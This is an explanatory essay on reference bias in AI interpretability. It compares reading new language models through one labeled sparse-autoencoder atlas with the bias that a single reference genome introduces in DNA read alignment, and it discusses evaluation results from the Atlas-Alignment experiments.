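# Reference bias in interpretability: what is missed when every AI model is read through one labeled atlas

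## How a new model is read through one labeled atlas

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model. One of its tools is an atlas, a catalogue of recognisable patterns in the internal activity of one well-studied model, with a short label for each. Making a new atlas for every model takes a lot of computing and checking, so some researchers have begun to read new models through an existing one. This saves most of the effort, but it means describing all the other models in the vocabulary of one model's catalogue, which can have gaps.

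### From activations to labels

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which typically has thousands of entries.

Single neurons, the entries of the list, are poor units to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition. A model has more things to represent than it has neurons, but only a few of those things matter in any given text, so it can represent each with its own combination of neurons and let the combinations overlap. Such a combination is a direction in the space of possible activations, and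 a direction that responds to one recognisable kind of input is called a feature.

To find these directions, researchers train a small network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a large store of activations. Its first layer, the encoder, converts an activation x into a strength f for each feature in a long list, with nearly all strengths at zero. Its second layer, the decoder, adds the feature directions d together in those strengths and so rebuilds the activation:

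x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant offset. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of many features at once. Without the second penalty, countless sets of directions would rebuild the activations equally well, but few would mean anything to a reader. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. One feature fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, and another fired on errors in code. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The rest was unexplained, so a dictionary is incomplete even for the model it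 comes from.

A newly trained dictionary identifies its features only by number. To label a feature, someone has to read the passages on which it fires most strongly and write a description. When there are millions of features, another language model usually writes the descriptions and people check a sample. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat such a description as a hypothesis. A good one predicts where the feature will fire on unseen passages, including near misses. Many labels are poor, however. *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, warns that labels from language models depend heavily on the wording of the request and can be too general to tell one concept from another. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) applied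 a strict test of clarity to automatic labels for four small models' dictionaries, and between 4% and 10% passed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that generates explanations of activations in ordinary language, but the atlases discussed here use labeled dictionaries.

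### Chess, from one model to another

Feature 13,419 of one model's dictionary means nothing in another model, because the other model has activations of a different length and its own directions. Researchers therefore usually train and label a new SAE for each model. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this repeated work a "transparency tax" and propose doing it only once. Their atlas is a labeled dictionary of about 16,000 features (they also try a larger one) for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Feature 13,419 in this atlas is labeled "Chess-related terminology and figures". The models they want to interpret, called subject models, include three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

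Puri and colleagues first run the same half a million short passages from a public collection through both models. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their values can't be compared token by token. Instead, for each passage, the researchers keep only the highest value that each atlas feature and each Llama neuron reaches. This gives two tables, one with a column for each atlas feature and one with a column for each Llama neuron, and both have one row per passage. Only the atlas columns have labels. Column 13,419, for example, is high wherever a passage is about chess.

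The next step is to fit an alignment map, a function that translates between the two tables. The map is a matrix T with a row for every Llama neuron and a column for every atlas feature. If S is the subject model's table and C is the atlas's, the fitting procedure looks for the T that minimizes ‖S − CTᵀ‖², and so best predicts Llama's values from the atlas's. The variant that performed best in testing, orthogonal Procrustes, permits only rotations and reflections, so the map cannot stretch some concepts and shrink others to get a better fit. The procedure relies on columns in the two tables rising and falling together, and uses no labels saying which passages are about chess.

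To apply the label to Llama, the researcher writes a query, a list with a one at position 13,419 and zeros everywhere else, compares it with each row of T, and ranks Llama's neurons by similarity. (Adding the resulting scores to the model's activations can also push its output towards a concept.) The top neuron in the base model responds to commentary on White's threats in a chess game. In the instruction-tuned version, the top neuron responds to a product description of a chess engine, and in the third version, to an assessment of whether active play makes up for lost pieces. Puri and colleagues print only one sample passage for each neuron, which is weak evidence of what the neurons do. Still, the same label covers all three passages, though their content is rather different.

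T has a row for every neuron in Llama, so the procedure describes every neuron in terms of atlas features, even when the atlas lacks the neuron's concept. A ranking always puts something first, even if nothing matches well. Researchers can also build queries only from features in the atlas.

### Three ways to be missing

Suppose a subject model has a feature for a narrow chess concept, the fortress, which is a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break down. The atlas may have no entry for it, for any of three different reasons.

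The atlas model may never have represented fortresses. A small model might group them with every other drawn ending, and no model represents a product or event that was absent from its training. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained two models to promote Lunaria Mousse, a dessert brand that does not exist, so that none of their reference models could have the concept. More work on the atlas model's dictionary would not help in such cases, because the model itself lacks the concept.

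Alternatively, the atlas model may represent fortresses, but the dictionary left them out. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the dictionary of 34 million features had entries for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were more likely to be missing. Chemical elements that came up often in the training text almost always had a feature, while seldom-mentioned elements did not. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one over the number of features in use. This rule comes from single-word names in a different model, so applying it to an atlas of 16,000 features is an extrapolation. If it held, concepts rarer than about one token in 16,000 would mostly have no entry of their own. Chess as a whole can be common enough to have one, with all its vocabulary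 counted together, but fortresses are surely too rare.

Which features a dictionary contains also depends partly on chance. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose showing that SAEs with identical training set-ups learn different features, so any one dictionary is only a sample of its model's features. Labels can also hide a concept that the dictionary contains. For example, someone searching for chess fortresses won't find a fortress feature labeled "chess endings."

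A missing entry in the atlas does not prove that the model lacks the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise warn that an inactive feature does not necessarily mean the information is absent, since a more specialised feature may carry the broader property. The chess concept of a fortress might be represented in an atlas as a mixture of "chess", "defence" and "stalemate", though a reader might not recognise it.

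Finally, there may be no word for the concept. Chess players have a name for the fortress, but a model might equally well group together positions that no player has thought to group. An English label could then only approximate the concept, and the direction may well be in the atlas under a misleading label. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that machine concepts can overlap only partly with human ones and that people should coin new words for them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried something close to this at Google DeepMind in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary, trained only that word on examples of a concept such as flattery or wrong answers, and asked the model what the word meant. Some of the answers contained what they call "machine-only synonyms", words that look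 unrelated to a human reader but change the model's behaviour in a similar way. This is some evidence that models group things in ways that human vocabulary does not, though it does not show how common this is.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Interpreto* argues more generally that a concept nobody can interpret may come from a bad model, a bad set of concepts or a bad interpretation, and that researchers lack ways to determine which. Each case needs a different repair, though. If the atlas model never had the concept, the reference needs another model. If the concept is rare, it needs a larger dictionary, and if the concept has no name, it needs new vocabulary. The atlas is therefore not the cause of every gap. An SAE trained on the subject model itself might also miss the fortress because fortresses are rare, and its labels would use the same English. A fair test would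 compare what the atlas shows of a model with what the model's own dictionary would have shown.

### Reference bias

Reference bias is a systematic error that favours what the reference contains and hides or distorts what it lacks. The term comes from genetics, where researchers long compared everyone's DNA with one standard sequence. A single atlas may do the same to concepts that are new, or that only one model has. Such a bias would fall mainly on the concepts that set a new model apart from the old one, which are often the reason for examining the new model. This would be a more serious problem than an alignment map that blurred every concept a little, which a better fit would reduce.

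As of December 2026, nobody appears to have directly measured how often a model's concepts disappear or get a wrong label when the atlas lacks them. A direct measurement would start from concepts shown to be present in the subject model but absent from the atlas. It would count how many disappear or are mislabeled, and compare that count with the result for concepts the atlas does contain.

Wu and Che used as their reference a joint dictionary trained on a panel of four models at once, and they built two versions with different panels. The dictionary left 53% of the variation in the activations of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, unexplained when Qwen was in the panel, and 73% when it was held out. For Mistral, a French model, the figure rose from 35% to 59%. Wu and Che read the Qwen gap as a measure of how much of the model lies outside the panel, but the gap probably overstates this. Qwen's own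 activations help set the feature strengths only when it is in the panel. When it is held out, the strengths come from the other four models, so the dictionary can describe Qwen less accurately even on concepts that all five share.

Ognev and colleagues froze a joint dictionary of small models and attached new models to it with a linear map in the style of Atlas-Alignment. The result explained 67% to 69% as much variation as each new model's own SAE did. When they instead trained a new encoder and decoder for each new model, with the same frozen dictionary in between, the figure rose to 97% or 98%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the alignment map, so unexplained variation alone is a poor guide to how many concepts an atlas lacks.

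## What a single reference genome hides

Geneticists have used a single reference for much longer than interpretability researchers have, and they have measured how it affects their results. A human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T), and a person carries two copies, one from each parent. Laboratories usually read it in fragments of 50 to 300 letters (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026, *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*). Each fragment is called a read, and it comes with no record of where in the genome it came from.

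A program called an aligner compares each read with a reference genome and places it where the letters match best. Every position ends up covered by a stack of reads, often about thirty. A second program then lists the positions where the person differs from the reference, a step called variant calling. If half the reads in a stack have an A and half have a G, the person probably inherited A from one parent and G from the other. If all the reads match the reference, the program reports no difference.

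The usual reference is GRCh38, released in 2013. It is a linear reference, a single sequence that all other genomes are compared with. It combines DNA from more than 20 people, but about 70% comes from one donor. Where people differ, the main sequence has one version (the reference allele) and leaves out the others (the alternative alleles).

### How mismatches add up

An aligner has to tolerate some mismatches, because people differ from the reference and sequencing machines misread letters. It also needs a limit on mismatches, or reads would align to many wrong places in the genome. The bias arises because the same limit applies to both kinds of mismatch.

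Suppose an aligner accepts at most four mismatches per read. A person has one copy of a gene that is identical to the reference and another that differs from it by three letters, so close together that every read from that stretch covers all three. The machine produces 15 reads from each copy. In each set of 15, six reads contain two sequencing errors and the others contain one or none. (Real machines usually make fewer errors, but this keeps the numbers round.)

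All 15 reads from the matching copy align, since two errors are well within the limit. Reads from the divergent copy start with three mismatches. A read with one error has four mismatches and still aligns, but a read with two errors has five, and the aligner rejects it. This removes six of the 15 reads, leaving nine. The reference version therefore appears in 15 of 24 reads, or 62.5%, when its true share is half.

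Sequencing the person more deeply would not help. With 150 reads per copy, 60 would drop out and the share would still be 62.5%, with less random scatter around that wrong value. If the divergent copy had five differences in that stretch, it would lose every read, even the error-free ones. The person would seem to have two copies of the reference version, and the only hint of a problem would be half as many reads as in neighbouring stretches. Matthews, Watson-Haigh and colleagues (2024), in *A gentle introduction to pangenomics*, point out that a region can drop out of an analysis this way, even though the reference contains it, because the person's version is too different.

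A skewed count like the one in the example is the mildest result. Reads can also align to the wrong place, usually one that resembles their true origin. Others may not align at all, and the analysis then leaves out whatever they contained.

### Skewed counts

Skewed counts are a particular problem for research on allele-specific expression, in which one of a person's two copies of a gene is more active than the other. Active genes produce RNA, so researchers can sequence the RNA and count the reads that carry each version. Degner, Marioni and colleagues (2009), in *Effect of read-mapping biases on detecting allele-specific expression from RNA-sequencing data*, did this for two Yoruba people, using 35-letter reads and an aligner that accepted at most two mismatches. Of 1,981 tests at sites where a person's two copies differed, 90 showed a significant imbalance. The reference version was ahead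 in 61 of those 90, including the eight strongest, and made up 52.2% of the reads overall, although there is no biological reason for a version to be more active because it is in the reference genome.

Degner and colleagues then simulated equal numbers of reads from both versions. When the reads had no errors, 50.7% of those that aligned carried the reference version. An error rate of 1% per letter raised this to 51.4%, and a rate of 5% raised it to 59.0%. This pattern is expected if errors and real differences count towards the same limit. The bias was much worse at some sites than these averages suggest, and about 0.7% of sites lost every read with the alternative version.

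Reference bias should be worst in genes that vary a lot between people, and the HLA genes vary more than any others in the human genome. They help the immune system recognise infections, and doctors match them between donors and patients for some transplants. Brandt, Aguiar and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Bias Overestimates Reference Allele Frequencies at the HLA Genes*, checked five of them in data from the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human variation. They compared the data with results from Sanger sequencing, an older and slower method they treated as correct, which other researchers had already used on these genes in 930 of the same people. In the catalogue, 18.6% of the genotypes (the pair of letters a person has at a site) were wrong. At about a quarter of the sites, its estimate of the reference version's frequency was off by more than 0.1. At the worst site the error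 was 0.56, enough to make a rare version look like the usual one.

Most of the wrong genotypes recorded a reference letter where the person had an alternative one. To test whether alignment was the cause, Brandt and colleagues counted the other differences from the reference in the 51 letters around each site. Where the catalogue overestimated how common the reference letter was, stretches with the alternative letter had 4.4 other differences on average, and stretches with the reference letter had 1.9. Where the estimates were accurate, the averages were almost equal, at 1.7 and 1.8. So the missing reads were mostly those that already had several mismatches, as in the invented example. Differences in the number of reads per site explained little of the error.

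Not all five genes showed this pattern. In HLA-B, 30 of the 32 sites with large errors in at least two populations were biased towards the reference, but in HLA-DRB1, 11 such sites were biased towards it and 11 away from it. The genome contains several near-copies of HLA-DRB1, and Brandt and colleagues suspect that misplaced reads from these caused errors in both directions. HLA-C, which varies less, showed only a weak bias.

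Discarding the unreliable sites would make the remaining data more accurate site by site. But it would also make the HLA genes look less diverse than they are, because the discarded sites were on average the ones where people truly differ most.

Brandt and colleagues describe the HLA genes as a worst case. The effect elsewhere is usually much smaller, though it seems to be widespread. *Estimating allele frequencies, ancestry proportions and genotype likelihoods* (2025) reports a bias towards the reference in all thirty people examined, ten each from Finnish, Japanese and Yoruba samples. How much this matters depends on the question. Panousis, Gutierrez-Arcelus and colleagues (2014), in *Allelic mapping bias in RNA-sequencing is not a major confounder*, simulated reads over 9.5 million common variants and found biased alignment at 15.6% of them, but concluded that it does little harm to studies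 that look for variants linked to a gene's total activity. Such studies compare whole genes between people, so losing some of the reads at one site probably changes the total only slightly. When a study compares the two copies of a gene within one person, the same loss can be mistaken for a real difference between the copies.

### Reads in the wrong place

Degner and colleagues tried to correct for the reference containing only one of the two versions at each known variable site. They replaced the letter there with a third one that people are not known to carry at that site, so that both versions had one mismatch. This removed the overall bias towards the reference, but the number of sites with a very strong bias did not fall, and some of them now favored the alternative version.

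The cause was stretches of DNA that resemble each other. Suppose the reference has a T at the site, and a nearly identical stretch elsewhere in the genome has a C at the matching position. A read with a C may fit both stretches equally well, in which case the aligner discards it as ambiguous, or it may fit the second stretch better, in which case the aligner puts it in the wrong place. Reads with a T do not have this problem. If the T in the reference is replaced with a third letter, T reads no longer match the true site better than C reads do, but C reads can still be discarded or misplaced because they match the second stretch.

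Degner and colleagues therefore simulated every possible read across each site in their data and dropped the 185 of 1,920 sites where one version aligned more often than the other. Replacing the letters had reduced the number of significant results from 90 to 82, and this filter reduced it to 53. The remaining results included more genes known to be active on only one parent's copy than chance would predict, which suggests that the filter had kept real effects. Around 40% of the original findings had probably come from the alignment or were too uncertain to keep.

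Reads also align to the wrong place when the reference has too few copies of a repeated stretch of DNA. If a person has three copies and the reference has one, reads from all three pile up in the same place. Small differences between the copies then look like variants at a single site, so an incomplete reference can create false variants as well as hide real ones. *Measuring, visualizing, and diagnosing reference bias with biastools* (Lin, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) shows an example near a centromere, the pinched part of a chromosome, where DNA is highly repetitive. With GRCh38 alone, the piles reached about 250 reads. When the researchers aligned the reads to a more complete genome first, the piles stayed at or below about 60.

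### Reads that align nowhere

In *Assembly of a pan-genome from deep sequencing of 910 humans*, Sherman, Forman and colleagues (2019) looked for DNA that is entirely missing from the reference genome. They took 1.19 trillion reads from 910 people of African descent, drawn from 19 populations in the Americas, the Caribbean and Africa, and aligned them to the reference, GRCh38. For each person, they collected the reads that did not align and joined overlapping ones into longer sequences. They then removed sequences shorter than 1,000 letters, contamination from bacteria and viruses, and duplicates. The remaining 125,715 sequences total 296.5 million letters, about a tenth of the reference's length.

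No one person has that much extra DNA. The average participant had 859 of the sequences, and the sequences found in at least two participants totaled only 81.1 million letters. Sherman and colleagues could place only 1,548 of the sequences at a specific location in GRCh38, and 387 of those fell within known genes. The function of nearly all the recovered DNA is unknown, if it has one.

The 296.5 million letters seem to be a poor measure of how far African genomes differ from a reference made from other people. Sequences amounting to 120.7 million of the letters also turned up in the genome of a Korean or a Chinese person, which they matched better than they matched anything in GRCh38. In *Building a Chinese pan-genome of 486 individuals*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2021) found 276 million letters of missing sequence in Han Chinese people, almost as much as Sherman and colleagues had found in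 nearly twice as many people.

Much of the explanation is that GRCh38 is unfinished. *Closing Human Reference Genome Gaps* (2020) counts 783 gaps in its main sequence, covering about 150 million letters. Most are in repetitive regions that earlier technology could not piece together. In 2022, an international consortium filled the gaps for a single human cell line and published the result in *The complete sequence of a human genome*. The new reference, T2T-CHM13, added nearly 200 million letters.

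*Uncovering Functional Sequence Gaps in Human Reference Genomes* (2025) reports that about 40% of Sherman and colleagues' sequences aligned well to T2T-CHM13. Of those matches, 94.5% were in DNA that GRCh38 lacks, mostly in repetitive regions. More than a third of the sequences had therefore been missing from GRCh38 because of gaps that one complete genome could fill. These sequences are not unique to people of African descent, since the cell line behind T2T-CHM13 is genetically closest to European populations. *Assembling unmapped reads reveals hidden variation in South Asian genomes* (2025) similarly reports about three times as much leftover sequence per person against GRCh38 as against T2T-CHM13.

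Even after one genome was completed, many sequences still had no good match. When the researchers tried assembled genomes from 47 people, the share with a good match rose from 40% to 83%. Much of the remainder is therefore DNA that some people have and others lack, and no single genome could include it all. Another 742 sequences matched weakly or not at all in any of the assemblies, and more than half appeared to contain genes. Similarly, a larger dictionary would fill some of the gaps in an atlas, but filling the others would require another model.

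Sherman and colleagues could do this work because an aligner can reject reads, which leaves a set of rejected reads to examine. Puri and colleagues' alignment map rejects nothing, so it leaves no such set.

Missing and misplaced DNA can also leave patients without a diagnosis. According to Folland and colleagues, about half of patients with a rare disease still have no genetic diagnosis after standard sequencing. They attribute many of these failures to short reads and an incomplete reference together. The two causes are hard to separate because a longer read can often be placed correctly using the same reference.

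### Measuring the bias directly

Brandt and colleagues could measure the bias only because a second sequencing method had supplied the right answers. Lin and colleagues wrote a program, biastools, that supplies them by simulation. It starts from a person whose two genome copies are already known in detail, in this case a much-studied man called HG002. It generates about 15 reads per position from each copy and tags each read with its true origin. The reads then go through an ordinary aligner. At every site where the two copies differ, biastools calculates the reference version's share of the reads at three stages:

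- **Simulation balance (SB)** is the share among all the reads generated from the site.
- **Mapping balance (MB)** is the share among the reads that came from the site and aligned back to it.
- **Assignment balance (AB)** is the share after software has judged, from the letters alone, which version each aligned read carries.

Subtracting the starting share, SB, gives the bias after alignment, MB − SB, and the bias at the end, AB − SB. In the invented example, SB is 15/30, or 0.5, and MB is 15/24, or 0.625, so the bias after alignment is 0.125. If the software judges all 24 surviving reads correctly, the bias at the end is also 0.125. Biastools plots the two numbers against each other and treats a site as balanced if it lies within 0.1 of the point where both are zero. The example lies about 0.18 away, so it counts as biased. Because the two numbers are equal, the bias must have arisen during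 alignment, and biastools classifies it as a loss.

If the first number is close to zero and the second is not, the right reads came back in the right proportions and something else distorted the count. Biastools calls this flux when more than five reads have arrived from elsewhere in the genome, and local bias otherwise. Local bias often occurs in short repeats, where an aligner can put an inserted or deleted letter in several equally good positions. Lin and colleagues obtained these counts for chromosome 20, with GRCh38 and a widely used aligner, Bowtie 2:

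| Result | What happened to the reads | Single-letter sites | Insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Little or no distortion | 52,173 | 10,386 |
| Loss | Reads with one version failed to align to the site | 2,108 | 628 |
| Flux | Reads from similar places mixed in | 495 | 112 |
| Local | Reads aligned to the site, but the software misjudged their version | 169 | 122 |
| Outlier | No single clear cause | 78 | 22 |

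About 5% of the single-letter sites and 8% of the insertions and deletions were biased, and almost three quarters of the biased sites were losses. Insertions are especially prone to loss because a read that contains extra DNA has fewer letters left to match the reference.

The reference causes only some of these losses. Another aligner, BWA-MEM, lost reads at 799 insertions and deletions under its default settings, which let it trim badly fitting ends off reads. A stricter trimming setting cut this to 435 with the same reference. By comparison, adding 13.5 million known variants to a third aligner's reference reduced its losses at insertions and deletions from 659 to 571. Ognev and colleagues got a similar result with a frozen dictionary, so in both fields a test of the reference has to keep the alignment method fixed.

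Simulation works only for a genome that is already known. For a new person, biastools can scan the stacks for symptoms of bias. It looks for unusually high stacks, unusually many differences from the reference, and positions where the mix of letters does not fit a person with two copies of each chromosome. Lin and colleagues tried this on the simulated reads, without giving the program the variants' positions. On chromosome 20, the regions it flagged covered 4.9% of the letters and contained 75% of the biased single-letter sites. They also contained 19% of the balanced sites, which are far more numerous, so fewer than one in five single-letter sites in the flagged regions were biased.

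The scan is also better at detecting pile-ups than complete losses, because it skips stacks that are lower than average. If a divergent copy lost all its reads and nothing else was wrong nearby, the stack would be low and every read in it would match the reference, so the scan would flag nothing.

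## The case for one well-made atlas

Geneticists have known about these errors since at least 2009, but GRCh38 is still the usual reference. Sharing it saves each laboratory from building its own and lets laboratories compare results position by position. Puri and colleagues make a similar case for AI models. New models come out faster than researchers can interpret them from scratch, but models trained on similar data seem to develop similar representations. If so, one carefully made atlas could serve many models, and researchers wouldn't have to repeat all the work for each one. They could also compare two models, or two layers of one model, in the same terms.

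### What a new atlas costs

The atlas in Puri and colleagues' experiments comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Training them used more than a fifth of the computing that went into OpenAI's 2020 large language model, GPT-3, and the activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk space (some 22 million gigabytes). Nearly all of this was for two fairly small models, with about 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

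Training a single dictionary takes far less compute. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary of 16,000 features on 4 billion tokens. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports training 30 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with an eighth as many tokens each, in about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Training 30 for the 9-billion-parameter version took about 60 hours. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a way to train dictionaries for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor. So training a dictionary for one layer of a small model is not much of an obstacle.

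Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that each new dictionary needs its own labels, which means running the model over a large collection of text again. This labelling, and the checking that follows, must be repeated for every layer and every new version of a model. The argument that one atlas saves work is therefore strongest for labelling and checking, and for people who want to read whole models instead of single layers.

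Fitting an alignment map takes little compute by comparison. Puri and colleagues used half a million passages, or about 15 million tokens, which is less than half a percent of the tokens needed for the smaller atlas dictionary. They estimate an overall saving of one to two orders of magnitude. Results were nearly as good with only 50,000 passages. However, the labels in their atlas came from an automatic method, so the experiments did not test the carefully checked atlas that the case for a single atlas depends on.

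### Why one model's atlas might fit another

Two hypotheses lead Puri and colleagues to expect a fit. The first, the Platonic representation hypothesis, is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when their training data and goals differ. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and named it after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. They argue mainly that fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for a model that does only one. Larger models are also more likely to find the best of these representations, and training seems to favour simple solutions, which would narrow the range further.

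Much of their evidence comes from image models. Among 78 of these, the ones that did well on more tasks also represented images more alike. To compare two models, Huh and colleagues find an item's nearest neighbours in each and calculate the share that the models have in common. On this measure, better language models also agreed more with image models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is a lot. An atlas needs less than this, because it only has to connect language models with one another, and these learn from much of the same text. Later measurements have narrowed the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) find that mainly the agreement about neighbours remains after correcting for model size, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) limits the convergence to how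 models represent their inputs.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models cannot converge on information that only one of them has, and that systems built for a narrow purpose may find shortcuts that no other system shares.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts as directions, so the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". If two models both do this, a matrix may be enough to translate between them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every concept is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral.

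The weak version is enough for an atlas if it holds for the concepts people want to look up. But as Lee and colleagues point out, evidence from one concept or one model does not show that it holds for others. They cite a study of two models that found linear representations of relations common in text, such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones, such as company and chief executive. If this pattern is general, the rare concepts that a dictionary is most likely to miss may also be the hardest for a linear map to carry over.

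There are also theoretical reasons to expect linearity in new models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces it to how models learn to predict text, which they all share, rather than to a particular architecture. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, if models give identical output probabilities, either all of them have a given linear property or none do. Separately trained models don't give identical probabilities, though. Lee and colleagues also note that the proofs about text prediction cover only a model's last layer, while Atlas-Alignment works with earlier ones.

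Puri and colleagues do not need either hypothesis to hold everywhere, because they can check the alignment separately for each model, as they do in their experiments.

### Do atlas features carry over?

The experiments compare orthogonal Procrustes with four other ways of fitting the alignment map T. Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, so T must satisfy TTᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. This means that every row of T has length one and is at right angles to every other row. Each row describes one neuron of the subject model in atlas terms, so no two neurons can have similar descriptions. Ordinary linear regression fits T without requiring TTᵀ = I. Covariance and correlation, which are simpler, measure how closely each neuron's activity follows each feature's. Semantic Lens takes the passages that activate a neuron most and averages the atlas's activity on them.

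To test whether a map preserves the meaning of atlas features, Puri and colleagues picked 100 features at random and recorded which passages in a second set of 500,000 activated each feature in the atlas. They then translated each feature into the subject model and ranked the same passages by how well the subject model's activity matched the translation. A good map puts the passages that activated the feature near the top.

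They score the ranking by average precision. They go down the list, note at each correct passage what share of the passages so far are correct, and average these shares. If the three correct passages come first, third and sixth, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72. A random order would score 0.046, because only about one passage in 22 activates a typical feature. With orthogonal Procrustes, the scores ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to 0.49 for Ministral, an 8-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, and for one layer of the instruction-tuned Llama. None of the other methods scored above 0.24 in this comparison.

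This is good evidence that much of what the atlas describes has a counterpart in the other models, since the features were a random sample and the passages were new. But the match is loose, because a score of 0.49 means that, averaged over the points where a correct passage turns up, roughly half of the passages are wrong. An average over 100 features could also hide some that translate very well and some that barely translate.

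The scores vary less with the choice of model than one might expect. Three sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, scored 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42. This rise is too small to show that larger models are more alike, because it could easily come from the choice of layer. Five layers of the same Llama model ranged from 0.38 to 0.49. Llama's layer 3 scored 0.43, close to the 0.44 of layer 25, even though the atlas describes only layer 20 of Gemma's 26 layers. This may be because the scores use only the highest value of each neuron or feature on each passage. They would then depend largely on which words a passage contains, and that information is available early in a model.

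The test also starts from the atlas, since it measures whether the subject model can recognise the passages that activate an atlas feature. If the subject model had a thousand concepts that the atlas lacked, the test would not cover them, and the map could score a perfect 1 without carrying over any of them.

### Finding the right neuron

The paper's most impressive result comes from a second test, which starts from the subject model. Puri and colleagues took neurons in layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama for which other researchers had already generated automatic descriptions. For each neuron, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 20 passages to fit the description. Puri's team ran the passages through the atlas model, averaged the feature activity to get a query, translated the query into Llama, and checked how high the original neuron ranked.

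The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores that give a neuron 1 for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. Orthogonal Procrustes reached 0.97, so the right neuron came first at least 93% of the time. The result was the same with atlases of 16,000 and 65,000 features.

The fitting method mattered much more than the size of the atlas. With the smaller atlas, Semantic Lens scored 0.80, correlation 0.25 and linear regression 0.03. Oddly, linear regression scored 0.85 with only 10,000 passages to learn from, and got worse as more were added. A researcher who tried only regression on the full set might have concluded that the two models had little in common.

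However, the 0.97 applies to a carefully selected group of neurons. According to an appendix, Puri and colleagues kept a neuron only if its description scored above 0.75 on their measure of reliability and the passages written for it activated that neuron more than any other in Llama. This left 454 neurons, fewer than 4% of the layer. They also seem to have ranked each neuron only against the other 453. Their chance score of 0.015 is what their formula yields for a list of 454, and a list of the whole layer would yield a much lower one.

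The filter makes sense for testing a map. If a description is wrong, the passages will miss the neuron's real concept, and a failure wouldn't show whether the translation was bad. But the filter also removes the neurons that matter most for reference bias. A neuron for a concept with no good English name would probably fail the first condition, and one for a concept new to the language model that wrote the passages would probably fail the second. The test shows that when a neuron has a clear meaning that people can put into words, the atlas can usually distinguish it from a few hundred others like it.

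### Steering with borrowed directions

Both of these tests measure correlated activity, which need not affect what a model does. Steering tests that effect more directly. Puri and colleagues chose ten topics, such as gardening, video games, and dogs and cats. For each topic, they combined 4 to 34 atlas features into one query, translated it, and added the result to the subject model's activations while the model continued short openings like "Once upon a time". GPT-4o mini judged whether the topic appeared in the continuation.

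The score corrects for continuations that would have mentioned the topic anyway. If r₀ is the share that mention it without steering and r is the share with steering, the score is 100 × (r − r₀)/(1 − r₀). For example, if 10% of continuations mention gardening without steering and 55% do with it, the score is 50. GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored about 24 and 25. Llama scored between 27 and 55 when the researchers steered one layer and 85 when they steered five at once. Random directions scored less than 8 in every case.

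In another comparison, the researchers set the atlas against the subject model itself. They had a language model write between 136 and 171 passages for each topic and computed one steering direction from Llama's own activations and one from the atlas, which they then translated. The scores for Llama were:

| Llama layer | Direction from Llama itself | Direction from the atlas | Random direction |
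|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

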